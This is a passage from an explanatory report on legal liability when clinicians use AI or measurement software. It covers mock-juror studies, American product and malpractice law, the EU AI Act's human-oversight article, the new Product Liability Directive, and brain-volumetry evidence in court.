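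The New Mexico Medical Board (2025) has likewise announced that it will continue to hold licensees responsible for the care they provide when they use AI. The FSMB is now revisiting its policy and has assigned a new workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*).

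### How mock jurors judged doctors who used AI

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested how ordinary people would judge such a case. They asked a representative sample of US adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

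Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table shows the mean ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
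| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In all three samples, participants thought best of the doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose instead had no clear protection. Legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI when it departed from usual practice, but these results suggest the law may not do so.

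In the first experiment, Tobia and colleagues excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. The remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, and the two groups that read about a doctor rejecting the advice were smaller than the two that read about a doctor accepting it. The exclusions may therefore have removed different kinds of people from different groups. However, the results were similar without any exclusions.

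Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. But the advantage of accepting standard advice over rejecting it fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in the 2023 replication. The two surveys recruited people through different companies and worded the question slightly differently, which could explain part of the change.

Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The physicians rated accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. They came from four university hospitals, so they may not be representative of the experts courts appoint.

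The woman's doctor most resembles the one who accepted standard advice, since a normal QTc supports an ordinary prescription, and that comparison favours her doctor. But jurors could expect more of her doctor, who had the tracing on the same page as the number, than of a doctor who received a recommended dose and had nothing to check it against.

#### Missed findings on a scan

Michael Bernstein of Brown University led a second experiment, on diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 participants acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether AI had assisted the radiologist, whether it had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.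 The results for the brain-bleed case were as follows.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Radiologists faced a large penalty for contradicting a correct AI. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist once they learn that AI makes mistakes.

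The woman's case is closest to the one in which the AI also missed the bleed. The radiologist gained little protection from the AI having made the same mistake until participants heard how often such mistakes occur. A low rate makes it look reasonable to trust a negative result. Her doctor would therefore want the Riyadh figure in evidence, though it would carry less weight if long QTs were common among the hospital's own patients.

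Bernstein's group then published a study of workflow in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found against a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, and 53% against one who had reviewed it twice, although both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody knows whether a second review would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as it did in the woman's case.

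These experiments tested how individuals reacted to short descriptions. Real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the evidence, and many malpractice cases settle before trial, though the expected verdict influences the settlement. If doctors believe the experiments' results, they have a legal reason to agree with the software. That would make them less likely to dismiss its correct results but more likely to accept its errors. For example, a doctor afraid to contradict a long automated QTc might stop a useful drug, even though most such values in Riyadh were false alarms.

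### The hospital and the maker in American law

A US hospital generally answers for the negligence of its employees, though not always for that of independent doctors who work there. It can also be liable for its own negligence. The woman could argue that the hospital had ignored complaints about the software's T-wave measurements, failed to install a correction or never trained its staff to check an interval. When a hospital selects AI tools for clinical decisions, the FSMB recommends that it educate physicians about the tools, give physicians performance reports and review the tools regularly. A hospital that had done none of this would be easier to portray as careless.

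The woman could bring a product-liability claim against the maker, arguing that the software was badly designed or that the company gave inadequate warnings. The company's first defence to the warning claim would be the learned-intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. Most states apply the rule to prescription drugs, and many also apply it to medical devices. If the company had told doctors to review every analysis, as GE does in its guide to 12SL, it would argue that this doctor had ignored the warning.

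However, the warning has to be adequate. A doctor who is told only to review the output does not learn from that instruction that the program tends to mark the end of flat T waves too early. The woman would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did, which is difficult if the doctor did not read the original warning. But the doctrine covers only warnings, so she could still challenge the program's design.

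Many states require a plaintiff who claims a design defect to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The plaintiff's experts could run other programs on the same tracing, as Meyers did when a second program flagged a long QT that the first had missed. The maker would answer that one tracing proves little, because the other program might do worse on the next thousand. It could also argue that some omissions, such as leaving out the words "prolonged QT" at fast heart rates, are deliberate and meant to limit false alarms.

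Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, can be harder to apply to software because courts developed it for tangible goods. An ECG machine with built-in software is plainly a product, but a court might treat a program that a hospital uses over a network as a service, and the patient would then have to prove that the company was negligent. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI and more inclined to look to whoever made the final decision.

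FDA clearance gives the manufacturer only limited protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, partly because that review concerns equivalence to an older device more than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most such claims for devices with premarket approval, which involves a much more detailed FDA review. Nearly all measuring software comes through 510(k), so its manufacturers are more exposed to state-law claims than those whose devices have premarket approval.

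Fault may be easier to prove with measuring software than with other AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, explains that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error and whether the clinician or the developer was at fault. But an expert can run the same version of an ECG program on the woman's stored tracing and see where it puts the end of the T wave, if the hospital has kept the digital recording and noted the software version.

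### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law addresses the problem partly through software design. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the output. The article does not mention under-reliance.

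For the woman's ECG, a maker could apply Article 14 by showing where the software ended the T wave, flagging doubtful measurements and publishing error rates for flat or notched waves. A warning about automation bias in the manual would be weaker, since the students in the prescribing experiment had received such a warning. The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

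Article 14 will not apply to medical devices for almost two years. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones the starting date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. The legislators gave the slow preparation of technical standards as a main reason for the delay. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

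Most AI-based medical software will count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because an outside body has to assess it before sale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with far fewer direct obligations, but the final law did not move them. A separate revision of the device rules, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, could still limit how far the Act applies to these devices.

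Many existing programs may escape Article 14 for longer. A system on the market before August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. This could give a company a reason to postpone a major improvement to its T-wave measurement. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter for some public hospitals.

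Older ECG programs might not count as AI under the Act. Its definition depends on a system's ability to infer, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. But the Omnibus lists "symbolic AI and expert systems" among the types of AI that assessment bodies may handle, so it is unclear whether a rule-based program such as 12SL counts. Hand-written rules can mislead a doctor as much as a neural network can, but Article 14 may protect the patient only when the program uses a neural network.

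### The new Product Liability Directive

A regulator can act on a breach of Article 14, but the article gives an injured patient no right to compensation. She would seek that under national malpractice law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers software, whether it is built into a machine, installed on a computer or supplied over a network. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date.

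| | AI Act, Article 14 | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Products, including all commercial software |
| Start for medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Earlier products | Exempt until a significant design change, with a 2030 deadline for public authorities | The 1985 directive continues to apply |
| Main effect | Duties on makers and hospitals | Compensation for injured people |

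Under the directive, the woman would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company had been careless. A court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and could presume a defect if it refused. It could also presume a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, so from 2028 a failure to meet Article 14 could help her claim. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, she might need to show only that a defect or the causal link was likely.

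Software is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its presentation and its reasonably foreseeable use, so one wrong QTc does not establish a defect. The company would argue that every ECG program makes errors and that it sold this one for use by doctors who confirm the results. The woman could reply that busy doctors will foreseeably accept normal numbers without checking them. A court would probably want to know how often the program makes errors of 70 ms and whether competing programs do better.

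If a court found the product defective, the doctor's failure to check would not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owed the woman. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage, although it may try to recover part of the money from that person under national law. A warning that a clinician must confirm every result could still help the manufacturer argue that its product was not defective.

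### Should the clinician carry the responsibility?

The main argument for holding the clinician responsible is that the clinician knows the whole patient. The software receives only ten seconds of voltage, but the doctor knows whether the patient has fainted, what else she takes and whether a relative died suddenly. The doctor can also repeat the ECG, test her potassium or choose another drug, and holds a licence that a board can withdraw. Making one person clearly responsible also stops the hospital and the software's maker from blaming each other and leaving the patient without compensation. Some clinicians accept this responsibility. A psychiatrist interviewed in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected the blame to stay with the doctor, who is "still supposed to be overseeing it".

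Critics reply that these powers help only a doctor who has some reason for doubt. The woman had no symptoms, and the number was normal. Viskin and colleagues' survey showed that most doctors can't reliably check it. The doctor also didn't choose the software's rule for finding the end of the T wave and may never learn that an update has changed it. A company that sells software to save time, but tells users on the label to confirm every result, gains from the unchecked readings and leaves the user with the legal risk.

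Defenders of clinician responsibility can answer that doctors use many numbers they do not control. A doctor who receives a potassium result from a laboratory does not repeat the test, but should notice if the result makes no sense for that patient. An ECG is easier to question because the doctor can see the raw tracing. This argument is strong when a QT interval is wrong by 70 ms, weak when it is wrong by 20 ms, and weaker still for brain volumes. A radiologist can inspect the outline of a hippocampus but not the scans of the reference group, and a neurologist who receives only the percentile can inspect neither.

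The effort needed to prevent an error also depends on who does it. Suppose hospitals use a program for a million ECGs a year and a manual check takes two minutes. Checking every ECG would take about 33,000 hours a year, and some of the checks would be wrong. The maker could correct a systematic fault once for all the ECGs, but it cannot know that one patient fainted yesterday. If the law put all the liability on either party, the other would have less reason to prevent the errors it is best placed to catch.

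It makes more sense to divide responsibility by what each party could have detected. The woman's doctor should be held partly responsible for missing a T wave that ended visibly late. If the true value had been 470 ms, the maker should bear a larger share if its program was less accurate than it should have been, and so should the hospital if it knew of the problem.

### Proposals for sharing liability

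Radiologists are divided on who should take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take it, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Courts in many US states can already divide liability by assigning each party a percentage of fault. If a jury valued the woman's injury at $1 million and assigned 50% of the fault to the doctor, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the software's maker, the maker would owe $300,000. Some states let her collect the full $1 million from any one of them, leaving that party to recover the others' shares. This protects her if one party cannot pay, but the parties still have to argue about what each of them could have noticed.

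Another option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects clinicians who have carried out a defined check. For the QT interval, this might mean looking at the T wave, asking about fainting and QT-prolonging drugs, and measuring by hand if either gave cause for concern. The maker or hospital would then answer for errors that the check could not reveal. Doctors would know what the law expected, but they could come to treat the check as a formality. Ordinary doctors would also have to be able to perform it, and makers would have to display the points between which the software measured.

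Legislators could instead place most of the liability on hospitals. A hospital chooses the software, can test it on its own patients and can bargain with the vendor over who pays for errors. A large hospital group could do this well, but a small clinic might have to accept the vendor's contract.

No-fault compensation would avoid much of the dispute. New Zealand compensates people for treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence, and Sweden has patient insurance for avoidable injuries. The woman would probably receive money sooner. But the scheme would need another way to make careless companies and hospitals improve, such as higher premiums or mandatory investigation of errors.

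In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI provider's or user's fault had caused harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. European claims against clinicians and hospitals therefore still depend on national law, while the new rules make claims against manufacturers easier.

### Brain volumes as evidence of head injury

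In lawsuits over accidents, a measurement can be the main evidence. Many people with a mild head injury have scans that look normal or show only nonspecific changes, so a low volume can help someone seeking compensation. *NeuroQuant® Revealed Hippocampal Atrophy in a Patient With Traumatic Brain Injury* reports on a man whose hippocampi totalled 4.37 mL, or 0.29% of his intracranial volume, which was below the 1st percentile for his age. The usual reading of his MRI had found nothing specific. The article attributes the shrinkage to his injury.

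The measurement alone cannot support that conclusion, because a low value has many possible causes and the hippocampi may have been small before the accident. The man's history may make the injury the most likely cause, but then much of the proof comes from the history.

American judges first decide whether a jury may hear evidence from this software. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, which federal courts and many states follow, they consider whether an expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known error rate and how widely specialists accept it. Supporters of brain volumetry count ten federal and state cases in which courts admitted results from NeuroQuant or NeuroGage, a related program, and none in which a court excluded them. They describe only one of the ten as including a written ruling that NeuroQuant met the *Daubert* standard,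 so the count shows little about how the other judges reasoned.

In rulings on related types of brain imaging, judges have left much of the dispute to the jury. Moriarty (2026) cites *Dickson v. United Airlines*, in which a federal court in Washington State ruled in 2021 that several forms of structural and functional brain imaging were reliable enough to serve as proof of traumatic brain injury at trial. In *Davis v. Adam*, which the National Law Review reports, the defence tried to exclude a neuroradiologist's testimony based on diffusion tensor imaging, an MRI technique that maps the brain's white matter. The defence argued that the technique was clinically unreliable and that he had not ruled out other causes. The federal court in Oklahoma let him testify that the plaintiff had a brain injury.

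Some forensic specialists would exclude more testimony. They argue that testimony on diffusion imaging will seldom be appropriate in cases of mild head injury, because changes in white matter have many causes. A small hippocampus also has many causes, so the same objection applies to testimony about it.

Supporters of brain volumetry report that people with long-standing mild head injuries have enlarged regions more often than shrunken ones. If an expert may treat either as a sign of injury, a healthy person is more likely to have an "abnormal" result. In the earlier example of a program that checks 18 independent regions, counting unusually large regions as well as unusually small ones would raise the share of healthy people with at least one abnormal value from about a third to more than half. An expert should therefore specify which regions matter before seeing the results.

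A judge who admits a brain-volume percentile as evidence accepts only that the method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the result. The jury still has to decide what caused that result. A scan from before the accident, measured with the same version of the software, would help with that far more than a comparison with other people.
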